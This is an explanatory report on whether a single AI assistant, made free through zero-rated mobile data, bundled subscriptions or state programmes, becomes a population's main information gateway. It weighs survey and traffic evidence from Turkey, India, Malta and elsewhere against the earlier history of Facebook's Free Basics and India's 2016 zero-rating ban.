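# Safety obligations when a single AI system becomes a population's main information gateway

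## What makes an AI system a population's main source of information?

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answer questions in ordinary language. Most people who use one can also turn to a search engine, a newspaper's site or a second assistant. In some markets, however, those alternatives cost money while the assistant is free, the assistant comes inside the messaging app that everybody already has, or a government distributes it. Most of a population may then come to look things up through one company's product, and its errors reach people who have little to check them against. The question of what the company owes those people in safety testing, language coverage and accountability also arose in the 2010s, when social networks and mobile operators made similar arrangements. Critics most often cite the case of Facebook in Myanmar.

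*Vodafone'dan ChatGPT işbirliği* (Özenen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the mobile operator Vodafone Türkiye announced that all its customers could use ChatGPT without drawing on their data allowance. The offer runs for 12 months and includes prepaid customers, according to the company's announcement in Haber Şefi's *Vodafone Türkiye, Müşterileri İçin Dünyada Bir İlke İmza Attı*. A prepaid customer who has almost used up the month's data and has no other free package might need to know how much of a medicine is safe for a child with a fever. Asking ChatGPT uses no paid data, but opening the manufacturer's leaflet, a hospital's site or a page of search results does. Opening a page that ChatGPT cites presumably does too, since the offer covers only ChatGPT, so the customer would have to pay to check an answer that may well be right.

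### The terms

Under zero-rating, a mobile operator does not charge for the data that a chosen service uses. CIMA, a Washington centre that studies news media worldwide, dates the practice's rise to the 2010s, when Facebook, Google and the Wikimedia Foundation each launched a version for people who could afford little data. Facebook's version, Free Basics, was an app that offered stripped-down forms of the social network and selected other sites. The Turkish offer covers only one service, but that service can look up pages across the web and relay their content, so customers get some of what is on sites that would cost money to open.

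A default interface is the service a person meets first without choosing it. A zero-rated service can easily become one, as can a service that a phone maker preinstalls, the owner of a messaging app builds in, or the state supplies. A main information gateway is the one service through which most people in a population look up or receive information, with few practical alternatives. A default interface need not become a gateway, because people may use other services instead.

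A deployer is the company that offers an AI model to the public, whether or not it built the model (the EU's AI Act uses the word more narrowly). Many of the people a deployer reaches may speak a low-resource language, one with little digital text and few labelled examples for training and testing models. Even a language with tens of millions of speakers can be low-resource. Language coverage means the languages in which the deployer has tested the service, monitors it and can handle complaints. An assistant may reply in many more languages than these, so users cannot tell from a fluent reply whether the service was tested in their language.

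### Four signs of a gateway

Four measurements help to establish whether a service has become a gateway. The most obvious is reach, the share of the population that uses the service. This share depends on which population is counted. More than 1 million Vodafone customers activated the free ChatGPT package in its first month, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone Turkiye tops 1 million ChatGPT package users in one month*. That is a lot for an operator's promotion, but a little over 1% of Turkey's population of some 86 million. The relevant population may also be smaller than a country. Speakers of one language, or the people of a province with one working network, can depend on a service that hardly shows up in national figures.

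Exclusive use is the share of people who use nothing else for the same need. Researchers have to specify the need, since a person may get election news from television but medical advice only from an AI assistant. CIMA cites a survey in eight developing countries by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, in which only 4% of respondents relied on zero-rating alone to get online. This low figure is a reason not to assume that free access traps people. But the survey measured reliance on free data of any kind rather than on one service for one purpose, and it predates today's AI assistants.

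An AI system is also more likely to become the main source of information when switching to another source is difficult. The easiest barrier to measure is the price of the data a user needs to answer the same question elsewhere, as a share of income. In *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa*, Google's Woodward (2025) named the fear of "running out of data" as one of two hurdles to the use of AI on the continent. The same fear can keep users on whichever service is free. The only alternative may also be in a language the user reads poorly, or consist of long written pages that don't help someone who prefers to ask questions aloud.

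The remaining sign is whether people chose the service. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have to decide to open a chatbot, whereas Google puts AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries, above the ordinary search results by default. Users can remove the summaries only temporarily, by adding "-AI" to a query or moving to another tab. Vodafone's customers are somewhere in between. They chose to activate the package, but their choice was between a free service and a web that costs money.

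A user count measures reach but not the other three. In the survey behind the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source of news. Of those who used chatbots for news, 24% said they did so because chatbots were the first place they went for most things, which would be 2–3% of all respondents. These questions were about news, and people may rely on assistants more for homework or health. Even so, the numbers fit poorly with *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), which already describes AI search systems as increasingly the "primary gateways to information".

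Fast growth is also poor evidence of dependence. Vodafone announced in July that mobile data use on ChatGPT had risen 36% per user per day, and that total ChatGPT traffic among package holders had reached seven times its earlier level, according to Haber Şefi's *Vodafone Türkiye’nin ChatGPT kampanyaları rekora koşuyor*. If both figures cover the same customers and period, roughly five times as many of these customers were using ChatGPT over the mobile network as before. Some may have been new to ChatGPT, and others may previously have used it only on Wi-Fi. Neither figure shows whether any of them stopped using another source of information.

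### How a feed, a search engine and an assistant deliver information

The parent with the feverish child may never ask a question on a social network. The platform gathers posts from accounts the parent follows, and often from strangers, then puts the ones it estimates will hold the parent's attention at the top. The parent may or may not come across a neighbour's advice about the medicine while scrolling.

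A search engine compares a query with an index of web pages and returns a ranked list of about ten. According to *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), the order depends mainly on relevance and the authority of the source, and partly on diversity, recency and personalization. The parent reads the titles and extracts, picks a page, and reads what a hospital or a pharmacist wrote there.

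With an assistant, the parent can ask in whole sentences and include the child's weight. The model either composes an answer from patterns learned in training or runs a search first and can merge tens of sources into one response. The parent reads that response and can ask a follow-up question. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) describes this as a move from navigation, where people choose from a list of sources, to synthesis, where they read a single answer. Search pages now often offer both. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview above the ordinary results for 51.5% of a representative sample of real users' queries.

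The words in a feed or a list of search results usually come from someone other than the platform, such as a neighbour or a hospital, and a parent reading them can take the source into account. An AI assistant generates its sentences when the parent asks, so no person wrote them beforehand. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) contrasts this with Diderot's encyclopedia, whose contents readers could see and contest. The paper argues that a claim appears in a model's synthesis because it is a probable pattern in the training text, and that no one can audit this process as they would a signed entry. The comparison fits a model that answers from its training better than one that has just retrieved web pages and links to them.

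Links restore some of what is lost, but *Answer Bubbles* (2026) documents that the sources beside an AI Overview can suggest a breadth that its text lacks. AI Overviews also draw on different sources from ordinary search results. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either for a query appeared in both. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, against 19% from search. Most of that gap exists because so few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of the sample did, so a little under half of those users say they always or often click through.

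A page of search results can show readers sources that contradict each other, as can a post and its replies. Readers of an AI assistant's answer learn of a disagreement only if the answer mentions it. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries across 243 countries in 2024 and again in 2025, and found less variety in AI results than in traditional ones in every category of information. The difference remained after they paraphrased a sample of both to make the writing style similar. How far an answer takes sides seems to depend a good deal on the product's design. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews took a stance in 33.4% of responses to sensitive queries, including political ones, while the same company's Gemini model did so in 5.6%.

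Outsiders can examine public posts and search results. A journalist can find a post at its address, count its shares and save a copy. Search results vary with place and user, but anyone can type the same query and see roughly what others saw. By repeating queries, Aral and colleagues found that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, and that France and Turkey got no AI Overviews in 2025. By March 2026, France was the only market surveyed by the Reuters Institute that still didn't have them. Companies rarely announce such decisions, and few people outside Google would have known of them without the repeated queries.

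This method works much less well on conversations with an assistant, which are typically private. Grok, which replies publicly to posts on X, is a partial exception, though *Asking Grok* (2026) concludes that even Grok may serve more as a private resource than as a public one. An answer can also depend on what the user typed earlier, and repeating a question does not reliably produce the same answer. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less consistent than ordinary search across two runs of the same query, and more sensitive to small changes in wording. A researcher can put test questions to an assistant to learn what kinds of answers it gives, but only the company with the logs can look up what it told the people of one district in the week before an election.

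### Who controls the gateway

Four parties share control over what reaches a phone user. The model developer trains the model and decides how much text in each language goes into it and which requests it should refuse. The app owner writes the model's standing instructions, decides where in the app the assistant sits, keeps the logs and runs the complaints channel, if there is one. The mobile operator sets the price of reaching this service and every other. Governments can fund services, block them or decide what is free. For example, South African operators have until 15 January 2027 to make the content of public benefit organisations data-free, as Davison reported in *Deadline looms for mobile network operators’ zero-rating obligations* (2026).

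One company may fill several of these roles. In the Turkish case, OpenAI is the developer, app owner and deployer, while Vodafone controls the price. Slovak Telekom has its own branded assistant and its own AI phones, according to Telecompaper's *Slovak Telekom offers AI assistant to other operators' customers*. Telecompaper's *Grameenphone integrates major AI models into MyGP platform with OneAI launch* reports that the Bangladeshi operator put ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and several other models into its app under a single subscription. Grameenphone deploys models it did not build, and its subscribers can at least compare one model's answer with another's. The African technology company Cassava runs an exchange where operators choose which models their customers get, according to TechCabal's *Cassava’s AI exchange connects African telcos to OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*.

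These parties want different things from the arrangement. In almost all the zero-rating deals that CIMA knew of, no money passed between the operator and the platform. The operator gained an edge over its rivals, and the platform gained users and their data. Both can get these benefits without anyone checking how well the service works in the users' own language. The evidence of dependence is also split among the parties. An operator could tell from its traffic records how many customers use little besides the free service, but only the app owner can see what those customers ask and in which language.

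## Is any AI system in that position today?

By December 2026, mobile operators, app owners and one government had made AI assistants free, or built them into apps that people already used, in markets from India to Zimbabwe. The companies readily announce these offers but seldom publish how many people take them up, and almost never publish what else those people use. This makes it much easier to show that an assistant has become a default interface than that it has become a gateway.

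### Free data

Since 25 May 2023, the Kyrgyz operator O! has not charged customers on any plan for the data ChatGPT uses. Vodafone Türkiye advertised its ChatGPT offer of June 2026 as a world first, although O!'s had begun three years earlier. O! did not give a number of users in its third-anniversary notice.

In Uzbekistan the free data covers several rival assistants. UzDaily's *Beeline Uzbekistan Launches the First Tariff with Unlimited Internet for AI Services* (2025), a sponsored post, describes a plan at 60,000 soums a month, a little under $5. Customers can use ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, DeepSeek and other AI services without using up their data, so they can put the same question to two of them at no extra cost. They also get 60 GB of ordinary data, about 2 GB a day, which is enough to open hundreds of web pages. Another Beeline Uzbekistan plan, *MULTI PLUS*, combines unlimited AI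 data with 40 GB for everything else. Customers with this much data have little financial reason to use only the free services, but a Turkish prepaid customer whose data has run out has a strong one, even though both operators zero-rate ChatGPT.

The largest announced plan was for Africa. On 11 November 2025, Google and Cassava Technologies announced that "eligible users" would be able to use the Gemini app without using mobile data and would get six months of Google AI Plus, a paid plan, for free. Cassava promised to arrange the free data through its network of partners. Neither company named an operator, a country or a start date. Techsoma reported at the time that the data-free access would begin immediately, but no operator seems to have confirmed since that it did.

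The free subscriptions are easier to trace. Econet, a Zimbabwean operator, promised its customers six free months of Gemini from May 2026, according to *Econet launches dedicated AI unit to drive digital transformation* (Business Times). The article does not mention free data. In August, *One year of Gemini, on us for students* (Okosi, 2026) announced a free year of Google AI Plus for college and university students in Africa. The offer covers 27 countries, up from six, according to *Google Extends Free Student AI Offer From Six African Countries to 27* (Whitehead, 2026).

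A free subscription gives people better models and higher limits, but they still need data to use them. Only free data would make Gemini cheaper to consult than the rest of the web. More than a year after the announcement, there is no public record of whether or where the free data in the offer became available, or how many people have used it.

### Free subscriptions in India

Between July and November 2025, three AI companies gave away paid plans in India. In July, the telecom operator Airtel began offering its customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan. In October, Google and the operator Jio announced a free 18-month Gemini plan. In November, OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, free for a year to people in India who signed up.

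Google valued the Jio package at about ₹35,100. Customers had to activate it in Jio's app. Those aged 18 to 25 could get it first, with all other eligible Jio customers to follow. None of the three offers made data for using an assistant cheaper than data for other websites, a kind of pricing that India has banned since 2016.

Under their original terms, the earliest of these offers, the free years of ChatGPT Go, began to expire in November 2026, and the first Jio subscriptions run until about April 2027. If most people then drop to a free tier or move to a rival, they did not depend much on the plan they had. If many start paying, they may depend on it or simply like it.

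Meta instead built its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Users don't have to install anything, activate a package or claim a subscription, which makes Meta AI the clearest case of a default interface in India. It is also one of the hardest to measure from outside, because people can use WhatsApp every day without ever asking the assistant a question. WhatsApp's number of users is therefore only an upper limit on Meta AI's reach in the app.

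### Malta's programme and the claim about the Emirates

Malta's state gives a year of either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot to citizens and residents aged 14 and over who take a free online course of about two hours, in Maltese or English, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). The University of Malta helped develop the course. Kenneth Brincat, who heads the country's digital innovation authority, described the subscription as a carrot to get people through the lessons, in an interview for GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*. He also said the government had not decided whether to pay for a second year.

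People signed up quickly at first, some 6,000 of them within 48 hours. BusinessNow.mt's *15,839 complete 'AI for Everyone' programme since its launch* reports that after seven weeks more than 29,000 had started and 15,839 had finished and received a subscription. By 3 November 2026, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished. Those who finished, including those who chose Microsoft's product, make up between 5% and 6% of a population of some 570,000.

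The later figures come from an answer in parliament by the minister Silvio Schembri, described in Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Schembri refused to publish the government's agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information, but offered to show it to one opposition member in confidence. The public therefore cannot check whether the agreement obliges OpenAI to test ChatGPT in Maltese.

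OpenAI (2026) called the programme a world first. This conflicts with a story, in circulation since 2025, that everyone in the United Arab Emirates gets ChatGPT Plus free. The story seems to go back to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, a data centre announcement in which the company wrote that the Emirates would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", without mentioning the paid plan in that passage. Khaleej Times checked the reports and found that the news outlets had cited no direct source for them. People in the Emirates could already use both the free and paid versions of ChatGPT. heise online's *ChatGPT Plus for everyone* called the reported offer apparently a hoax.

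However, IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports OpenAI as saying that an enhanced version of ChatGPT would be free across the country. The company may have told reporters more than it put in writing, so "hoax" is perhaps too strong. Even so, nobody seems to have documented a way for residents to claim a free subscription or a count of people who received one, while Malta has both. OpenAI's claim to be first therefore looks right for ChatGPT Plus, provided that "all citizens" means all those who finish the course.

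### How many people get news from chatbots

The widest international evidence on reliance is about news. The Reuters Institute (2026) based its annual report on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. YouGov ran the survey online between mid-January and the end of February 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region in every market (Reuters Institute, *Methodology*).

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but they remain far behind older sources. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that, on average, 54% of respondents got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' sites and apps. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source, so roughly nine in ten of those who use chatbots for news each week mainly get their news elsewhere.

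People who use chatbots for news also tend to have plenty of other sources. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news weekly, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Much of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already relied more on platforms for news.

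Four percent of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news, say they always or often click through from a chatbot to a news source. Readers can easily mistake this for a percentage of users. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* put it next to the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news, as if both figures described users. That reading makes users look about ten times less likely to click through than they say they are.

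Chatbot users may still overstate how often they click, because the answers are self-reported and people like to seem careful. But they were more likely than users of search or social media to say they click to verify the news or learn more about the source. That is some evidence against exclusive reliance on chatbots, at least among people who can afford to open the link.

A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, and this use ranks especially high in Turkey and Hong Kong. A chatbot can therefore affect which newspapers people believe even if they get most of their news elsewhere.

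### Whom the survey misses

The survey provides the least evidence about the populations most likely to depend on a free assistant. Its only African markets are Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa. Its 48 markets do not include Ethiopia, Myanmar, Zimbabwe, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan or Malta. Of the three countries described so far where an operator certainly offers data-free ChatGPT, the survey covers only Turkey, where YouGov finished its interviews about four months before Vodafone's offer began.

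Even when a survey includes a poorer country, its sample may leave out most of the people there. According to the Reuters Institute's *Country and market data* (2026), the respondents in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English-speakers rather than the national population. In Kenya and Nigeria, YouGov interviewed only people aged 18 to 50. It set no education quotas in either country, or in Morocco, Peru or Thailand.

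This probably biases the results in two directions. Young, connected English-speakers are more likely than their compatriots to have tried a chatbot, so the survey is likely to overstate chatbots' national reach. But they can also read much of the web, and many can afford the data to open it. People who read only Hausa or Amharic, or who have bought just enough data for messages, have fewer alternatives, so exclusive use, if it is common anywhere, is probably common among them.

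### Uses other than news

People also ask assistants about things other than news, so overall use is higher. Weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 across six markets (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US), according to an earlier survey cited by the Reuters Institute. In Malta, 46.5% of the population already used generative AI before the government's programme started, which GovInsider ranks behind only Denmark and Estonia.

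The evidence for poorer markets is thinner and comes mostly from companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India. In its sponsored post, Beeline Uzbekistan cited web-traffic estimates that ranked ChatGPT as the country's third most popular website in June 2025, with 7.17 million visits. Visits overstate the number of users, because one student can account for dozens in a month. The same post cites a figure from the recruitment company HeadHunter that 64% of employed professionals in Uzbekistan use AI tools. Professionals are a small part of the population and among the most likely to use such tools at work.

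All these figures measure only reach. A survey could come closer to detecting a gateway by asking people what they would use if their first source of information, for example on medical questions, disappeared.

### India, Malta and Zimbabwe

India's 100 million assistant users far outnumber Malta's population but make up only about 7% of India's. Competition makes exclusive dependence on one company less likely, since an Indian phone user could at one point get free access to paid plans from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. Chatbots also compete with other sources of information. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 18% of the Indian sample used chatbots for news each week, according to ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it*. In 2026, 58% of the Indian sample got news from YouTube and 56% from WhatsApp, according to The News Minute.

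Switching between assistants in India costs little because the data to reach each one is priced the same. Most people also had to choose the assistant they use, but the one inside WhatsApp is an exception. If WhatsApp users came to ask it most of their questions, Meta could gain a gateway that nobody chose, and competition among free subscriptions would do little to prevent it. The published figures don't show that this has happened.

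Malta has higher reach, but only if all generative AI products are counted together, and even then the figure is 46.5% of the population. People who got a subscription from the state chose between two products and had to take a course first, so they are unlikely to have started using the assistant by accident. They can also use the ordinary web in English, one of Malta's two official languages. The government's offer of a free year of one of the two products gives both companies a good chance to form habits, but it doesn't yet make the population dependent on either one.

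Zimbabwe is closer to the kind of market the worry is about, but connectivity is limited there. The country had 6.45 million internet users, about 38.4% of its people, according to Gavi's *Zimbabwe rolls out a parenting app for caregivers craving evidence-based info*. Even if all of them used Gemini for everything, most Zimbabweans would still get their information in some other way. There is no public count of how many internet users took up Econet's offer.

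Econet is large enough that making one assistant free to reach would matter. It had about 13 million mobile subscribers in 2020, according to UNICEF's *Virtual Launch of the Internet of Good Things (IoGT)*. That was about twice Gavi's later count of internet users, so many of those subscriptions presumably belonged to people who didn't go online or who held more than one. Econet also zero-rated a UNICEF site with health and other practical information at that time. An operator can offer a free source like this alongside an assistant, which would make the assistant less of a gateway. Cassava's exchange could have the same effect because it offers a choice of models.

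### How far the premise holds

On these figures, no stand-alone assistant is yet the main information gateway for a whole country. Many are default interfaces, and several are backed by an operator or a state that could make them harder to avoid. An assistant may already be the main gateway for smaller groups, such as prepaid customers in the last week of the month, but nobody has published the data needed to tell.

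Google Search is a stronger candidate than any chatbot. It handles the great majority of the world's searches, and with AI Overviews its users can read a model's answers without changing their habits. The page still shows the usual links, and Google restricts the summaries for breaking news queries and shows a row of news articles instead. Whether Search counts as an AI gateway depends on how many people read only the summary.

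Of the free-data offers, Kyrgyzstan's fits the premise best. The mobile operator O! has made data for one assistant, ChatGPT, free on every plan for more than three years, in a country where many people speak Kyrgyz, a language with little digital text. The operator's traffic records could show how many of its customers open ChatGPT and hardly anything else, but it has not published them.

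## Does free access to one service narrow what people use?

The best available evidence on whether a free service replaces other sources or adds to them comes from the 2010s, when mobile operators first made Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter free. Researchers found that people use a service more once it is free. It is much less certain that they use other sources less, and this seems to depend on how poor they are.

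### How an operator makes one service free

A mobile operator counts the data that passes through each SIM card. To zero-rate a service, it has to recognise that service's traffic and leave it out of the count. Gegenhuber, Mayer and Weippl (2024), in *Zero-Rating, One Big Mess*, investigated how seven operators in Austria, Croatia and Romania did this. In one test they connected to an app's server under a false host name, and in another they reached it through a rented server at a different address. They checked which traffic was charged to learn whether the operator identified the service by address, host name or both. They found potential problems at almost all seven operators, including wrongly configured rules. Such errors can make customers pay for data advertised as free. Most operators also exclude advertisements and outside content from the offer.

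Operators can still profit from giving data away. Research ICT Africa's *Much ado about nothing* (2016) describes zero-rating in South Africa as a way for late entrants to gain market share. Free access may also create demand. In 2010 the Turkish operator Turkcell offered a basic version of Facebook free for a promotional period, then charged for the full version. Mobile Facebook use rose 820% in the first year, according to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in the United States. Facebook was growing quickly on phones everywhere at the time, so the promotion can't account for the whole rise.

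### What Free Basics contained

Free Basics, which grew out of Facebook's earlier Internet.org app, was running in 63 countries by 2017. Anyone with a SIM card from a partner operator could open it. For *Inside the Walled Garden*, Sen, Ahmad and colleagues (2017) put two small websites of their own on the service and traced the traffic. A request from a phone in Pakistan usually passed through a Facebook server in Frankfurt and another in Sweden or Oregon before reaching the website. According to Facebook's *Technical Guidelines*, this routing let operators identify the traffic and exempt it from data charges.

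A site had to work without JavaScript, video or high-definition images, and Facebook blocked sites that broke these rules until they complied. Facebook's *Participation Guidelines* also prohibited internet calls, file transfers and photos larger than 200 KB. These limits suited cheap phones and kept the operators' costs down. The free version was also slow. Sen and colleagues found that paid connections on the same SIM card were 4 to 12 times faster. Facebook's servers limited the free speed, and some operators seem to have reduced it further. The median free speed on the Pakistani operator Zong was 20 kilobits a second, so the largest permitted photo would take 80 seconds to load.

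Facebook chose the sites on Internet.org. Its *Free Basics* page later described an open platform that any site meeting the guidelines could join, but CIMA reported in 2018 that meeting the technical standards did not guarantee inclusion. Facebook also decided which sites appeared on the first screen and which appeared only after users tapped "more". It declined to explain the distinction, according to Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017). In Mexico, the only local site on the first screen belonged to the foundation of Carlos Slim, whose company Telcel was the partner operator.

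Users who followed a link out of Free Basics had to pay for data. In Kenya, users saw a data-charge prompt as soon as they tapped an employment site, even though it was listed in the app's main menu. Some operators instead made a light version of Facebook free. Global Voices' *Philippines* (2017) describes how this version's free mode hid photos, videos and outside websites until the user switched to paid data. In free mode, a user could see that a friend had shared a news story but could not read it.

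### Two predictions

Facebook called Free Basics an "onramp" because it expected people who had never been online to discover what the internet was good for and become paying customers. Critics called it a walled garden because they expected people who could reach Facebook for free but had to pay for everything else to stay with Facebook.

If Facebook was right, many users should have first come online through a free service and later bought data, whereas the critics' view implies that free users kept to free content. Both could happen in the same country, since a student might be able to afford a data bundle next month when a farm worker can't.

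### Who came online, and who stayed

*Is zero rating really bringing people online*, from the Alliance for Affordable Internet, reports the largest survey on this question, covering 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries between November 2015 and February 2016. Nearly nine in ten had used the internet before they used a zero-rated plan. The share who first came online through zero-rating was higher in India (15%) and Peru (22%). These results give little support to the claim that zero-rating generally brings people online, though 15% of users in a country of India's size would be a lot of people.

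About 10% of respondents had used zero-rating. Of these, 28% had stopped and were now paying for data, 35% combined a free service with a paid plan, and 37% used only free options, meaning the zero-rated service and public Wi-Fi. That 37% is just under 4% of the whole sample, which probably explains the low figure CIMA cited for people who relied on zero-rating alone. But among people who had used zero-rating, relying only on free access was common. Most of the 28% who now paid for data had presumably been online before using zero-rating, so their switch doesn't show that the free service led them to pay.

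Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, paid for interviews in several countries. ITWeb Africa's *Zero rating not an on-ramp to the internet* reports that none of the people interviewed in Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa had first come online through Free Basics or another zero-rated offer. Many combined free and paid services to save money, but poor respondents in Rwanda spent most of their online time in free content. TechSmart reported that bundles with unlimited WhatsApp and Facebook were very popular in Rwanda, while Nigerians were sceptical of free services and often hadn't heard of them. Mozilla campaigned for net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all traffic alike, but not all of its findings supported that position.

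The focus groups in Myanmar, also part of Mozilla's project, fit the critics' prediction less well. *Myanmar's walled garden has holes, big ones* (2017), by the Asian policy research institute LIRNEasia, reports that most active users of free content also used Google, news websites and other apps. They described following links from Facebook to outside sites, which was more common in cities than in the countryside. But an earlier summary (LIRNEasia, 2017) noted that many respondents didn't know Free Basics offered anything except Facebook. Some people with free Facebook did not distinguish it from the rest of the internet. Helani Galpaya, one of the researchers, thought price was not the main reason for this, since in Myanmar Facebook was the internet "whether it's free or not".

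### Measuring use on phones

People often misremember how they use their phones, so measurements are a useful check on the interviews. Princeton CITP's *How Does Zero-Rating Affect Mobile Data Usage?* used an app that recorded data traffic on the phones of several hundred South Africans. After the operator Cell C zero-rated WhatsApp in November 2014, the average customer's monthly WhatsApp traffic on the mobile network rose from about 7 MB to 22 MB. WhatsApp traffic over Wi-Fi, where Cell C's prices didn't apply, rose more than sevenfold to about 17 MB.

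The rise on Wi-Fi suggests that free data forms habits that carry over to other connections. But use of some apps also rose on networks that had not zero-rated them. People may have used these apps more because their friends did, or the apps may already have been growing in popularity. The researchers called the results preliminary, and the published version, *Exploring the walled garden theory* (Chen, Feamster and Calandro, 2017), presents the work as exploratory. The reported results also do not show whether Cell C's customers used other apps less, as the walled-garden argument predicts.

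There are stronger economic studies of a related practice, charging by data use. McManus, Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing of Internet Usage Steer Consumers or Meter Usage?*, analysed an experiment in which an American home-broadband provider charged households this way. The main effect was that heavy users paid more, not that people moved from streaming video back to television subscriptions, as regulators had feared. Poorer people who go online by phone may react differently from these households, which already had home broadband. Prince and Greenstein (2021), in *Mobile Internet usage and usage‐based pricing*, found a pattern of mobile use suggesting that data caps constrain low-income users most. If so, making one service free should also change poorer people's choices most.

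### News outlets and languages

If free access worked as an on-ramp to the internet, it should also have brought readers to the sites it covered. CIMA asked news outlets in four countries whether this had happened. Rappler, a news site in the Philippines, built a light version for Free Basics and ran workshops in poorer communities to teach people to use it, but very few people read full Rappler stories there. Rappler's head of research, Gemma Mendoza, blamed the loss of the videos and graphics that had made the site popular. More people saw Rappler's headlines on free Facebook, but they had to pay for data to read the articles. In Jamaica, where operators zero-rated more than 250 government websites, the state news service could not tell how many of its readers came through free access.

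CIMA's interviewees also worried that people who saw only headlines would believe false ones, because they could not look further without paying. This is plausible, but CIMA did not measure whether it happened.

The choice of content may also have discouraged readers. Local researchers tested Free Basics in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines for Global Voices' *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?* (2017). None of the versions served the languages of the local population adequately, and in Pakistan and the Philippines the app came in only one local language. It offered many services from American and British companies but lacked public service sites and independent news. Facebook replied that the study contained significant inaccuracies and that a small group of contributors could not speak for millions of users. A team of seven could check which languages and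 sites the app offered, though it was too small to establish how people felt about the app.

### India's ban

In 2015, when fewer than one in five Indians had mobile internet, Facebook launched Internet.org in India with the operator Reliance Communications. The service gave people free access to Facebook and about two dozen other websites that Facebook had picked. Activists and technologists started the Save the Internet campaign, arguing that an operator and a platform should not decide which sites people could reach for free. Some news companies joined them, even though free distribution could have brought them readers. Times Internet, the digital arm of a large newspaper group, promised to leave if its direct competitors did the same. Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist and leading campaigner, told CIMA that an outlet that left on its own gave an advantage to any rival that stayed. During the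 dispute, Facebook renamed the service Free Basics and opened it to applications.

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India began a public consultation in December 2015 and issued its *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* on 8 February 2016. The regulations forbid operators to vary the price of data according to the content a customer uses, or to offer refunds and other deals with the same effect. "Content" includes every application and service on the internet, so the rule covers an AI assistant. Fines are 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million rupees. Operators may cut prices for emergency services or in a grave public emergency, and they may give away data that works for the entire internet.

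The regulator worried most about Indians who had never been online. It reasoned that they would see only the sites operators selected, so operators would shape what they knew. Cheaper content might do little harm in a country where most people already had access. The regulator also doubted that free access to a few sites would lead people to the rest of the internet. If people were offline because they could not afford data, free sites would not give them the money to buy it. This argument is persuasive about people who could not afford data, but less so about the people Facebook hoped to convert, who could pay but did not yet see why they should.

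The regulator thought clear labelling would not solve the problem either, because people learn what the internet is worth only by using it. It considered judging each offer separately, as the United States and the European Union did, but rejected this as slow, uncertain and favourable to companies that could afford long legal disputes. It was also concerned about competition, since small sites would struggle to get the same terms as large ones, and about free speech, which in Indian constitutional law includes the right to receive a range of views.

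Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India three days later. That September, Reliance Jio, a new operator separate from Facebook's partner, launched with several months of free access to the whole internet. Its rivals cut their prices, and India gained hundreds of millions of internet users over the following years. The ban neither caused nor prevented this growth. But Jio's network required a 4G phone, while Free Basics had worked on much older ones, so some people may have lost a free service and gained nothing for several years.

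### "Some access is better than none"

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, defended the programme in 2015 by arguing that ending it "won't increase social inclusion or close the digital divide" (quoted in the Centre for Internet and Society's *Free Basics*). His argument is hard to dispute in the case of people who would otherwise be offline. Research ICT Africa similarly argued that giving free access to popular and useful content is better than restricting it, and Global Voices conceded that some internet is better than none.

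The disagreement is about what people would have had instead. Most people who used free services had been online before. In a survey by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, 82% of respondents said that if free access had to be limited, they would prefer the full internet with a time or data cap to unlimited use of a few sites. CIMA suggested free access to everything at very low speed, or a small data allowance in return for watching an advertisement. Most operators told the Indian regulator that there was no other or better way to provide free access. Jio's launch is a strong counterexample, though few companies could afford to copy it. Zuckerberg's argument still has force where no operator will offer even a small data allowance for general use.

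### What changes with an AI assistant

Free Basics gave customers simplified versions of a website's own pages. An AI assistant that searches the web sends the customer only its answer, so a page's content can reach someone who couldn't afford to open it. The website doesn't have to apply for inclusion or build a light version. In this respect, an assistant free of data charges is probably much less restrictive than Free Basics, because it can draw on a hospital's advice or a small newspaper's reporting that Facebook would never have included.

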